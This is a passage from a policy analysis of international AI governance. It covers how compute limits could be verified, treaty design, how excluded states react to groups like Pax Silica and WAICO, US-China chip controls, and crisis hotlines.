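Some enforceable trade rules could obstruct AI oversight. Digital trade chapters often stop governments from demanding a company's source code as a condition of selling in their market, and the Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* recommends revising or removing these clauses because they hinder regulation. A government that wants to inspect AI systems should check what it has promised its trading partners. Kushe and Mugdha suggest adding reciprocal duties to report AI incidents that may cross borders. These duties would suit trade agreements better than a training limit, because a dispute panel can establish whether a government sent a report on time, and the threat of a trade penalty could plausibly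 outweigh the embarrassment of reporting.

### What others can verify about computing

Monitoring a limit on training requires finding the chips and learning what they are being used for. Finding them is much easier, because large data centres take many months to build, need a great deal of electricity and are visible from space. A rival that spots one under construction has time to respond before the chips can train anything, which keeps the detection delay short.

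| Method | Who could use it | Access needed | What it can show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, building permits and power data | Any capable government or research group | None inside the site | Location and rough size of large data centres | What the chips are doing |
| Chip production and sales records | Supplier states and chip makers | Company records | How many chips a country should have | Smuggled chips and foreign rentals |
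| Devices attached to chips or their network | Inspectors, with the host's agreement | Inside the data centre | Whether activity fits a declared use | Undeclared sites; tampering |
| Saved snapshots of a model in training | Inspectors | Selected chips and training records | Whether a run matches its declaration | Chips missing from the register |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Inspectors or foreign governments | Staff | Intentions and hidden projects | False or frightened witnesses |

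Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, considered how states could oversee training and deployment that use thousands of advanced chips. They identified six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Because the layers overlap, a state that cheated would have to defeat several at once. They also warned that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent, so their work supports investing in research more than promising that governments can verify a limit today.

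Yonadav Shavit described how snapshots could work in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of it to check that the fingerprints matched. They would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If a hidden run used 1 percent of the registered chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one chip from that run.

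However, random checks cannot find chips missing from the register, and chips smuggled into China would be an obvious gap. So even a bilateral agreement between the United States and China would need help from Taiwan and other suppliers to keep the register complete.

Training is also becoming harder to tell from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, so much of the computing goes into generating answers, as it does when a company runs a model for customers. Devices that measure only power or network traffic may not reliably distinguish the two. Inspectors would then need to see more of the developer's code and data, which the developer and its government have strong reasons to protect.

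### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is the conflict between transparency and security. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state gains a dangerous military advantage. For some weapons, no level of access meets both conditions.

A simplified version of their model shows how this happens. Suppose that a secret attempt to arm costs a state 1 and has a 10 percent chance of producing weapons worth 30 to it, so the expected gain is 2. The deal is worth 5 to the state. It loses the deal if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons become visible, or if the attempt fails and monitors catch it. To deter cheating, the total chance of losing the deal must be at least 40 percent, so monitors must catch at least a third of failed attempts. If satellites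 and spies catch only a fifth, the deal needs inspections as well. But those inspections may also show where the state's defences are weak. If any inspections thorough enough to raise the share caught to a third would also make an attack tempting, the two states cannot make a deal that both will keep.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three cases that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. His fear had some basis, since American intelligence did use the UN inspections to spy on his government. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits without them. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies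 could count from outside. During the Cold War, most agreements between Washington and Moscow likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

The three cases are important, but they are not a random sample, and other obstacles mattered in each. Vaynman's later book gives more weight to domestic politics. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarises the book's argument that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can make arms control possible. Still, the conflict between transparency and security explains why a state with nothing to hide might refuse inspectors, which distrust alone does not explain.

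AI commitments are hard to verify because inspections can expose secrets. An inspector in a data centre might learn how a developer trains its models, which military agencies use them or how to sabotage the site. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is harder when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, because monitors need more access, and when the technology is deeply embedded in the economy and armed forces, because that access exposes more secrets. Both problems apply to AI computing, where the same chips can run a shopping service and a targeting system, sometimes in the same building.

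Negotiators can ease the conflict by choosing a limit that takes less access to verify. A cap on the number or size of large data centres would be cruder than a cap on dangerous training and would restrict harmless uses too, but rivals could check much of it from outside, as they once counted warships. Devices that reported only whether a training run exceeded a limit would be more precise, but both sides would first have to trust that the devices reported accurately and revealed nothing else.

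The venue affects who sees the secrets that inspections reveal. In a bilateral deal, inspectors usually report directly to the rival government. An international inspectorate could keep the details confidential and tell other states only whether it had found a breach. That would help if both sides trusted its staff, but Iraq's experience gives them reason not to. With a larger membership, more governments may also try to obtain the information.

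### One treaty or many tailored deals

Besides verifying that a state follows the rules, its partners may have to pay it to accept them. Thompson and Verdier imagine a founding state that can offer everyone the same treaty or negotiate separately with each state. A single treaty must offer enough to attract the member with the highest compliance costs, so the others receive more than they needed, an excess Thompson and Verdier call the "member surplus". Separate deals avoid this surplus, but the founder has to negotiate and maintain each one.

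Suppose five states would need payments of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 to accept a safety rule. A single treaty that pays every state the same amount must pay each one 10 to attract all five, for a total of 50. Five separate deals, each tailored to one state, would cost 20. A treaty that pays each state 4, with a side deal that pays the last state another 6, would cost 26. The best choice depends on the cost of making and running each agreement.

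| Cost of each agreement | One treaty | Five separate deals | Treaty with one side deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | **25** | 28 |
| 3 | 53 | 35 | **32** |
| 30 | **80** | 170 | 86 |

Separate deals work best when agreements are easy to make, a single treaty works best when they are very hard to make, and a mixture of the two works best in between. The founder could also leave out the state that would require the most in return for joining. Thompson and Verdier expect the most exclusion when the member surplus is high and deals are also hard to make.

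They compare these predictions with existing agreements. Governments protect foreign investment mainly through bilateral treaties, which are easy to negotiate because most follow a standard model. Affected companies report violations themselves. Trade and climate agreements mix common rules with special terms. Nuclear weapons control is also mixed, and in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier treats the superpowers' individual threats and inducements as an efficient part of the multilateral system, since countries had very different reasons for wanting a bomb.

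Thompson and Verdier's often-quoted figure of 4,950 bilateral negotiations for 100 countries counts every possible pair, so it overstates the number a single founder would need, which is 99. A larger weakness when applying their model to AI is that they assume states keep their promises after signing. They count monitoring as a cost of making agreements, but no payment will secure a promise if cheating is profitable and nobody can detect it.

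For AI, their argument favours combining common rules with tailored terms. Reporting serious incidents should be a small burden for most states, so one set of rules would avoid dozens of separate negotiations. Limits on frontier training would place very different burdens on the United States, China and a country that only hosts data centres, which is a reason to add tailored terms. Those might include access to computing for the host country, or matching inspections for the United States and China.

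Tailoring offers to each state works only if the founder knows roughly what each one needs. Thompson and Verdier expect states to exaggerate their costs when the founder cannot check them, because claiming higher costs brings a higher payment. This is likely to be a serious problem for AI agreements, since governments keep much of their AI capability secret. The founder may then do better to publish one offer for everyone and accept that states with higher costs will stay out.

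## Predicting how excluded states will react

Few agreements include every state they affect. The founders may leave a state out because attracting it would require too many concessions, or because they do not trust it. The excluded state can ignore the group, ask to join, retaliate against the members or found its own group. Before sending invitations, an official can roughly forecast the reaction by working out what the group would take from the excluded state and what that state could do in response.

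### How membership alone can raise tension

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when other states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. For example, a state that protects itself with fixed fortifications frightens its neighbours less than one that protects itself with tanks.

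AI fits the second condition closely. If several governments pool chips, models and security research, an outsider sees much the same activity whether those governments intend to defend their own networks or break into other people's. Whether AI meets the first condition is less clear. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers who strike before the owners install a fix, but it also helps owners who search first.

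Excluding a state can raise tension in four ways, even before the group acts. The outsider may take its exclusion as a sign of hostile intent. It also stops hearing what the members discuss, so it has to plan for more possibilities. If the members share technology or suppliers, the outsider loses relative power even if its own capabilities haven't declined. It may also start recruiting for a rival group before the remaining states commit. These problems need different remedies. Publishing the group's discussions addresses the outsider's lack of information, but it won't reassure a state whose relative power the group reduces.

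### What an outsider can infer from exclusion

A worked example shows how much exclusion should affect an outsider's view of a group's intent. All the numbers are illustrative. The outsider starts by giving a 30 percent chance that a new group is hostile. It believes that a hostile group would exclude it with probability 0.9 and a benign one with probability 0.5, since benign groups also leave states out, for example to keep talks short. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance of hostility after exclusion:

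(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.27 / 0.62 ≈ 44%

Accession terms are also evidence. Suppose that a benign group would offer fair terms with probability 0.8 and a hostile one with probability 0.3. An offer alone would lower the chance of hostility from 30 percent to about 14 percent:

(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.65 ≈ 14%

An outsider usually learns first that it is not a founder and later whether it may join. The table combines these two pieces of information, assuming that, for either type of group, excluding a state from the founders does not affect whether the group later offers it membership.

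| What the outsider has seen | Chance that the group is hostile |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| Exclusion | 44% |
| Exclusion, then an offer of fair terms | 22% |
| Exclusion, and no offer | 73% |

The last row shows the risk for founders who have not got round to writing accession terms. Once an outsider expects that a benign group would offer terms, failing to offer them does more damage than the original exclusion.

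The outsider escalates once its suspicion is strong enough to justify countermeasures. Suppose countermeasures would cause it a loss of 4 but prevent a loss of 10 if the group is hostile. They are worthwhile once the outsider puts the chance of hostility above 40 percent. It would have waited at 30 percent, but it acts at 44 percent. If the group is benign, it sees the countermeasures as an unprovoked attack on its trade and concludes that it was right to exclude that state.

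An offer reassures only if a hostile group would be reluctant to make it. If hostile groups learned to publish attractive terms and then reject every applicant, and so made offers with probability 0.7, an offer would lower the chance of hostility only from 30 to 27 percent. Similarly, a state would learn nothing from being excluded if benign groups excluded it as often as hostile ones did. A small country without a chip industry should therefore infer little from being left out of a club of chip makers.

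### Joining, or building a rival

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber explained in *Ruling the World* (2000) why states sometimes join a group they wish had never formed. When several states go ahead without another, they can remove the status quo it preferred. Gruber called this "go-it-alone power". Suppose a state receives 10 if no group exists, 6 if a group forms without it and 7 if it joins. Once the group forms, the state will join even though it is 3 worse off than before, and the founders may present its signature as proof that everyone gains.

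Gruber's examples include Mexico, which sought a trade agreement with the United States after Canada obtained one in the late 1980s. Mexican exporters and the investors they needed stood to lose if Mexico stayed out. Mexico's government also wanted a treaty to protect its market reforms from later governments, so the pressure of exclusion only partly explains its decision.

A group that shares chips, contracts or minerals among its members can make outsiders worse off and so pressure them to join, unlike a group that restrains its own AI training. But the pressure depends on what alternatives they have. If the state in the example could get 8 from a rival group, it would join that group instead.

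An offer to cooperate may have the same effect as exclusion if the outsider cannot accept its terms. In 1947 the United States offered Marshall Plan aid to the Soviet Union as well as to Western Europe. Moscow objected to the joint planning and economic disclosure that came with it, withdrew, and made its neighbours refuse too. In 1949 it founded its own economic bloc, Comecon.

NATO was founded in 1949, but the Soviet Union did not create the Warsaw Pact until May 1955, days after West Germany joined NATO. In 1954 Moscow had proposed joining NATO, and the Western powers had refused. The delay suggests that Moscow was reacting more to the addition of West German strength than to the alliance's existence. This evidence is not conclusive, because the Soviet Union already had separate treaties with its neighbours and so had less need of a pact.

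### The record of alliances and international organisations

In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds used a much larger sample, pairs of states in each year from 1816 to 1944, to test whether defensive alliances deter or provoke. States with allies pledged to defend them were less likely to become targets of threats or force. States whose allies had promised to help them attack, or to stay neutral, were more likely to start a dispute.

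In *Do Alliances Really Deter?* (2015), Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers challenged the finding on deterrence. They studied what happened after states formed new defensive alliances, and found that the alliances generally did not prevent disputes and made war more likely before the nuclear age. Leeds and Jesse Johnson replied in *Theory, Data, and Deterrence* (2017) that this design could not show what would have happened without the alliances. Using a different design and revised data, they again found that defence pacts deterred.

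Their disagreement is hard to settle because states look for allies when they feel threatened. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state's yearly risk of a dispute rises from 2 to 10 percent when a neighbour rearms, and that a new alliance then reduces it to 7 percent. The alliance has deterred the neighbour, but a researcher who compared only the 2 percent with the 7 percent would conclude that it had provoked the neighbour. On balance, the evidence suggests that clearly defensive promises deter somewhat, but it is less clear that new alliances between already hostile blocs do.

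*Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* (Charles Boehmer, Erik Gartzke and Timothy Nordstrom, 2004) studied pairs of states in the decades after the Second World War and found that sharing more international organisations did not reliably reduce conflict between them. Security organisations with institutions strong enough to mediate or enforce did reduce conflict, though less so when their members disagreed.

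These results apply only loosely to AI groups. The studies count threats and uses of force, while the reactions to AI groups have so far been export licences, tariffs and new organisations. More importantly, a defence pact harms an outsider only if the outsider attacks, whereas a ban on chip sales harms it however it behaves. The ban therefore gives the outsider no reason to behave better unless the members say what would end it. The study of organisations applies more easily. Admitting a rival to an AI forum that only holds discussions will probably do little for peace, so leaving it out may do little harm.

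### Chip controls and China's answer

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The equipment controls needed support from the Netherlands and Japan, because Chinese companies could otherwise have bought from suppliers there. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it, and each acted under its own law. On 30 June the Dutch government published rules covering some of ASML's machines. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect on 23 July.

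On 3 July, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and other electronics. It produced almost all the world's gallium. The timing suggests a response to the Dutch rules, but the US Treasury Secretary was also due in Beijing that week, and officials must have prepared the measure earlier. The link to US controls was clearer in December 2024, when China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the day after the United States widened its chip controls on 2 December.

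The most serious exchange came in autumn 2025. On 29 September the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions on listed companies to any business they owned by half or more, which brought in thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. China responded on 9 October by adding five rare-earth elements to the seven it had restricted in April. It also claimed the right to license foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with individual reviews for uses in advanced chips and in AI with military potential. President Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff.

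Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea on 30 October. The United States suspended the rule on subsidiaries for a year, and China suspended its October controls but kept the April ones. The two leaders extended the truce to 10 January 2027 at later meetings, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither side had consulted a group before imposing its measures, so an exclusive venue did not cause this round of escalation.

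### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Pax Silica began in December 2025, about six weeks after the truce, when seven countries signed its declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington technology-policy institute ITIF, describes the group as an effort to reduce dependence on vulnerable supply chains. China's mineral controls had just exposed that vulnerability, so the group was partly a result of the earlier escalation.

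The pact grew quickly. India signed in February 2026. Bloomberg interpreted this as a sign that relations with Washington were recovering after a difficult year (*India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security*, 2026). Tanner and colleagues count ten more partners at the June summit, including the European Union, Chile and Panama. ITIF put the total at 25 by August.

Gruber's theory would explain this growth by the fear of being left out. The members also had economic reasons to sign. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions new opportunities for European business, and the US State Department offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for projects. Signing a non-binding text commits a state to little, so we cannot tell from the number of members which motive was stronger.

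The *Pax Silica Declaration* does not mention China, but it includes complaints about "overcapacity", "unfair dumping practices" and "excessive dependencies" that Western governments often make about China. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) openly describes the aim as reducing dependence on China. A Chinese official would learn more from this wording than from the membership list, since the founders also left out close partners. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative but notes criticism that it excludes Canada and Mexico.

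Premier Li Qiang had already proposed China's own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai in July 2025. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that he warned of an AI "monopoly". For a year, no country formally announced that it would join. On 16 July 2026, three weeks after the Pax Silica summit, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. According to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), they included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries.

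China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and records that the UN Secretary-General attended. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that at least five more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July.

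Kazakhstan signed both agreements. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning 35 partner governments that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and a competing framework. Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026) quotes a line from the letter: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it. China's foreign ministry replied that each country had the right to choose its partners (ChinaTechNews.com, *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides*, 2026).

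Kazakhstan can resist such pressure better than most states. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) reports that the country mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of what American reactor operators received. If Washington forced it to choose, Washington could lose a supplier that Pax Silica exists to secure. A state in both groups can also tell each side what the other is doing when they would otherwise have to guess.

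In November 2026, ten of the Pax Silica participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Israel, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The declaration creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). Science and Technology Daily, the official newspaper of China's science ministry, nevertheless called it an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain (*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, 2026).

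### Telling the group apart from the controls

News of the San Francisco Declaration appeared on 16 November, the same day the US Commerce Department issued its new chip rule. Tang (2026) explains in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the rule requires data centres abroad to identify their end users if they serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass the chips on.

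The licence rule was an American measure separate from the new declaration, although anyone who saw both announced on the same day could easily take them for a single policy. The rule applied to Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica that had just signed the declaration. Indonesia and Brazil, founders of WAICO, might see the licences as a punishment for joining China's group, but Singapore's inclusion makes that less likely.

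Comparing the main episodes helps to separate the effect of a group from the effect of the controls.

| Date | Measure | Exclusive group | New limits on China | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US chip and equipment controls | No | Yes | Chinese complaint at the World Trade Organization |
| Mid-2023 | Dutch and Japanese equipment controls | Unpublished understanding | Yes | Chinese licences for gallium and germanium |
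| December 2024 | Wider US controls | No | Yes | Chinese ban on sales of three minerals to the United States |
| September 2025 | US rule on subsidiaries | No | Yes | Chinese rare-earth controls, then a truce |
| December 2025 | Pax Silica | Yes | No | Criticism of exclusive groupings |
| November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | Yes | None immediately | Criticism in the state press |
| November 2026 | US rule on rented chips | No | Yes | A Trump–Xi summit three days later |

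China's mineral controls followed restrictions on its access to technology, whether or not a group had backed those restrictions. China responded mainly with statements to groups that imposed no new restrictions. For instance, Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Chinese spokesperson objected to "exclusive groupings" when asked about an American plan to track AI supply-chain cargo through Panama. The plan is a pilot for a system that could later cover other Pax Silica economies.

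Seven episodes are too few to support a firm conclusion, and both groups formed during the truce, when Beijing had a separate reason to hold back. The truce may also explain why the November rule did not stop the summit, where the two leaders reached an understanding on military AI.

Pax Silica cannot have caused the proposal for WAICO, which came five months earlier. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) plausibly links the organisation's rise to American export controls on chips and models, but China would have had reason to seek leadership among developing countries even if it could buy every chip it wanted. Pax Silica may have hurried the signing in July 2026, but the annual AI conference in Shanghai, which opened the next day, explains the date equally well.

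A group can still matter by making controls work. Dutch and Japanese participation closed off the obvious alternatives to American equipment, which made the 2022 controls much more damaging to China. Officials should therefore expect retaliation to depend more on how much the members' combined measures will hurt than on the group's name or ceremony.

### The case for exclusive groups

Some governments will risk provoking excluded states to gain benefits that only an exclusive group can provide, such as denying technology to a rival. If the rival would use advanced AI for attacks, keeping chips from it may prevent more harm than the resulting tension causes. China's limited output of AI chips suggests that the equipment controls have slowed it. Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in building its own chip supply, according to AsiaOne, though he had an obvious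 interest in defending the policy.

He also noted that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they could buy under licence, while China tried to build its own. This suggests that the longer an embargo lasts, the more the excluded state invests in doing without the product, and the less the members can later gain by offering to sell it.

Exclusive controls can also create bargaining power, because a government with no restrictions in place has nothing to trade away. In the truce of October 2025, each side suspended a measure to get the other to do the same. But both measures were only weeks old, so the truce mostly returned the two sides to where they had been in September, after a month in which a misjudgement could have made matters much worse. Controls are more useful in bargaining when a government has decided beforehand what it wants in exchange.

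The best argument for Pax Silica is that it can deter China from banning mineral exports. If the members open new mines and refineries, a ban will hurt them less and Beijing will have less to gain from it. Kazakhstan, for example, is due to get a plant that can make 15 tonnes of gallium a year. But such projects take years, and China may use its leverage before it fades. A supply group can therefore make a crisis more likely in its first years but less likely later, which is a reason to build stockpiles early and keep the first announcements low-key.

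An exclusive group is therefore easier to justify if its purpose is to protect its members rather than to weaken the outsider. Protecting members is also closer to building Jervis's fortifications, since a mineral stockpile, for example, threatens nobody.

### Making exclusion less provocative

Founders can start by publishing accession terms on the first day. The Pax Silica Declaration has no procedure for joining and refers only to "trusted partners", which leaves China to guess whether any change in its conduct would qualify it for membership. A fair condition describes behaviour that a state could adopt, such as giving six months' notice before restricting mineral exports. How members decide on applications matters as much as the terms. The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that limit missile exports, in 1987. China applied in 2004, but members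 decide by consensus and have never admitted it. Published terms will not reassure outsiders that have seen a group handle applications this way.

An organisation that any state can join can still face opposition from states outside it. WAICO is open to all sovereign states, according to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, yet the State Department still drafted a letter telling its partners to stay away from rival frameworks. Washington is probably worried about who leads the organisation, which accession terms cannot change.

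A narrow remit helps an outsider see where cooperation stops. Pax Silica's declaration covers everything from energy and minerals to data centres and frontier models, so a Chinese planner cannot tell whether a meeting is about gallium or an embargo. Separate agreements on mineral stockpiles, incident warnings and export controls would be easier to interpret, and China could join the first two without affecting the export controls. The members would have to keep the subjects separate, because an outsider that sees a stockpiling group start coordinating an embargo will also distrust the next narrow group.

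Advance notice is more difficult, because it can defeat the purpose of a control. The Netherlands announced in March 2023 that it would restrict exports of chip-making machines, but the main restrictions took full effect only at the start of 2024. Chinese buyers used the delay, and China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 24 percent in the second quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third. By contrast, Tang reports that the American rule of November 2026 took effect at once, on the day Trump left for Asia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as an interim final rule, which an agency can issue before it takes public comments.

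Founders can avoid this trade-off by disclosing meetings earlier than controls that depend on surprise. They lose little by telling an excluded state weeks ahead that a group will meet, who will attend and what it will discuss. They can explain such a control privately on the day they issue it, including what it does not cover and what would lead them to lift it.

The founders should arrange talks with the excluded state before announcing anything, and continue them alongside the group. Washington and Beijing agreed on their AI dialogue in September 2026, two months before the San Francisco Declaration and the chip rule, so China had a channel for asking what the new measures meant. The group should also space out its own announcements, because a declaration and a chip rule published on the same day will look coordinated even if different offices prepared them. A gap of a few weeks would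 have almost no downside for the members.

These steps will not help much if the founders do intend to weaken the outsider, because it will judge the founders by the controls. In that case, they should assume it will retaliate where it has the most leverage, and before the controls take effect they should secure other supplies of whatever it sells them.

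## Setting up direct channels between rivals

Two governments that could seriously harm each other need a way to talk in an emergency, whichever groups they belong to. States usually set up such channels in pairs. A pair can respond quickly because only one government has to approve each reply and it is clear who has to answer. Neither side has other delegations to impress. A warning may also expose the sender's weaknesses, so the sender wants few readers. If each government that receives a message has an independent 5 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 5 percent with one recipient, about 40 percent with ten and about 87 percent with forty.

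Some emergency warnings go to many states. Only five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross their borders. Such warnings suit facts that many countries need, such as where the radiation is heading. But the question of whether an event was an attack mainly concerns the state that suffered it and the state it suspects. An AI incident can raise both kinds of question, so states may need a bilateral line as well as wider warnings.

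### Public threats and private retreats

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1994 that public threats between states are credible because a leader who makes one and then backs down looks weak at home. He called this penalty an audience cost. A bluffing leader would be reluctant to risk it, so the other side can learn something about a leader's resolve from a public threat.

Shuhei Kurizaki pointed out in 2007 that publicity also makes it harder for the other side to give way. Suppose state A threatens conflict unless state B halts a cyber operation. B would lose 3 points by halting, each state would lose 5 in a conflict, and either government would lose another 6 at home by retreating in public. Once A has made its threat in public, it would rather fight and lose 5 than retreat and lose 6, so B should believe the threat. But B would lose 9 by giving way in public, so it would rather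 fight too.

If the threat is private, B would lose only 3 by halting the operation, so it will halt if it thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that A will fight. Otherwise B will continue, but A can then back down without embarrassment. A private threat therefore works best when the target already has reason to take it seriously, while a public one is more useful when the target doubts the threat and would lose little at home by giving way.

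Evidence on audience costs is mixed. In Michael Tomz's 2007 survey experiments, Americans thought less of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who had stayed out of the dispute. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard replied in 2011 that leaders in real crises rarely make threats clear enough to trap themselves. Governments without competitive elections can face similar pressure. Jessica Chen Weiss found that China allowed anti-American protests in 1999, after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade, but prevented them after American and Chinese military planes collided in 2001, when it wanted room to compromise.

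Governments can make public demands and negotiate privately at the same time. In October 1962, President Kennedy publicly demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, while his brother privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey.

Open talks suit promises that a government wants others to hold it to, such as a published rule on which AI incidents it will report. Governments can better handle the incidents themselves in private, where an official can admit a mistake or drop an accusation. But when talks are secret, outsiders cannot press a government to keep a promise they have never heard of. Publishing the number of alerts each year, without their contents, would let outsiders apply some of that pressure.

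### What made earlier channels work

During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. The hotline carried text over a pair of teleprinter circuits because written messages reduced the risk of mistranslation and gave leaders time to think. Operators sent test messages every hour.

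In the Six-Day War of June 1967, the US and Soviet leaders exchanged about 20 messages over the hotline, including both reassurance and a threat. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, President Johnson used the hotline to explain to Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the ship. Two days later the Soviet premier used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance, and Johnson sent the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria.

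The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships and aircraft followed each other closely, sometimes pretended to attack and occasionally collided. The agreement required commanders to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and avoid aiming weapons at passing ships. Each navy reported incidents to the other through naval attachés, and officers met every year to review them.

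By a commonly quoted American count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year by the early 1980s. Better relations in the 1970s probably explain part of the fall, but the navies kept the arrangement going after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The arrangement could not settle policy disputes. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about the right to pass through Soviet waters.

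Channels between the United States and China have a worse record. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. Chinese officials did not return the US ambassador's calls for about 12 hours. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. China refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

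Washington and Beijing already had a telephone link between their leaders in 2001, and their defence ministries had one in 2023, so equipment was not the main problem. The successful channels gave staff the authority to respond and a routine that kept them in practice, and both sides wanted the channels to work. American and Soviet crews faced similar risks, whereas American forces patrol near China far more than Chinese forces patrol near the United States. Chinese officials have compared safety rules for these encounters to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. If danger discourages American patrols, Beijing gains something by not answering calls.

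The two militaries have since begun to meet more regularly. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that their crisis working group met on 2 and 3 November. Two weeks later, officers in Shanghai reviewed a year of conduct under the rules for air and sea encounters, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). These meetings resemble the naval reviews of the Cold War, but they do not prove that anyone would answer in a crisis.

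### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The US and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A White House technology official and the State Department's acting technology envoy led the American team, while the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that American technical experts faced Chinese political officials and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, the American team was also too generalist. On either account, the teams lacked matching experts who could compare tests of advanced models.

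The presidents made a joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons that November. Formal discussion of AI risks then stopped for almost two years, although unofficial talks continued. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of talks since 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

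MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks (aisafetychina, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). The dialogue took about 18 weeks to begin. On 20 September the two countries' trade negotiators also discussed AI in New York, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

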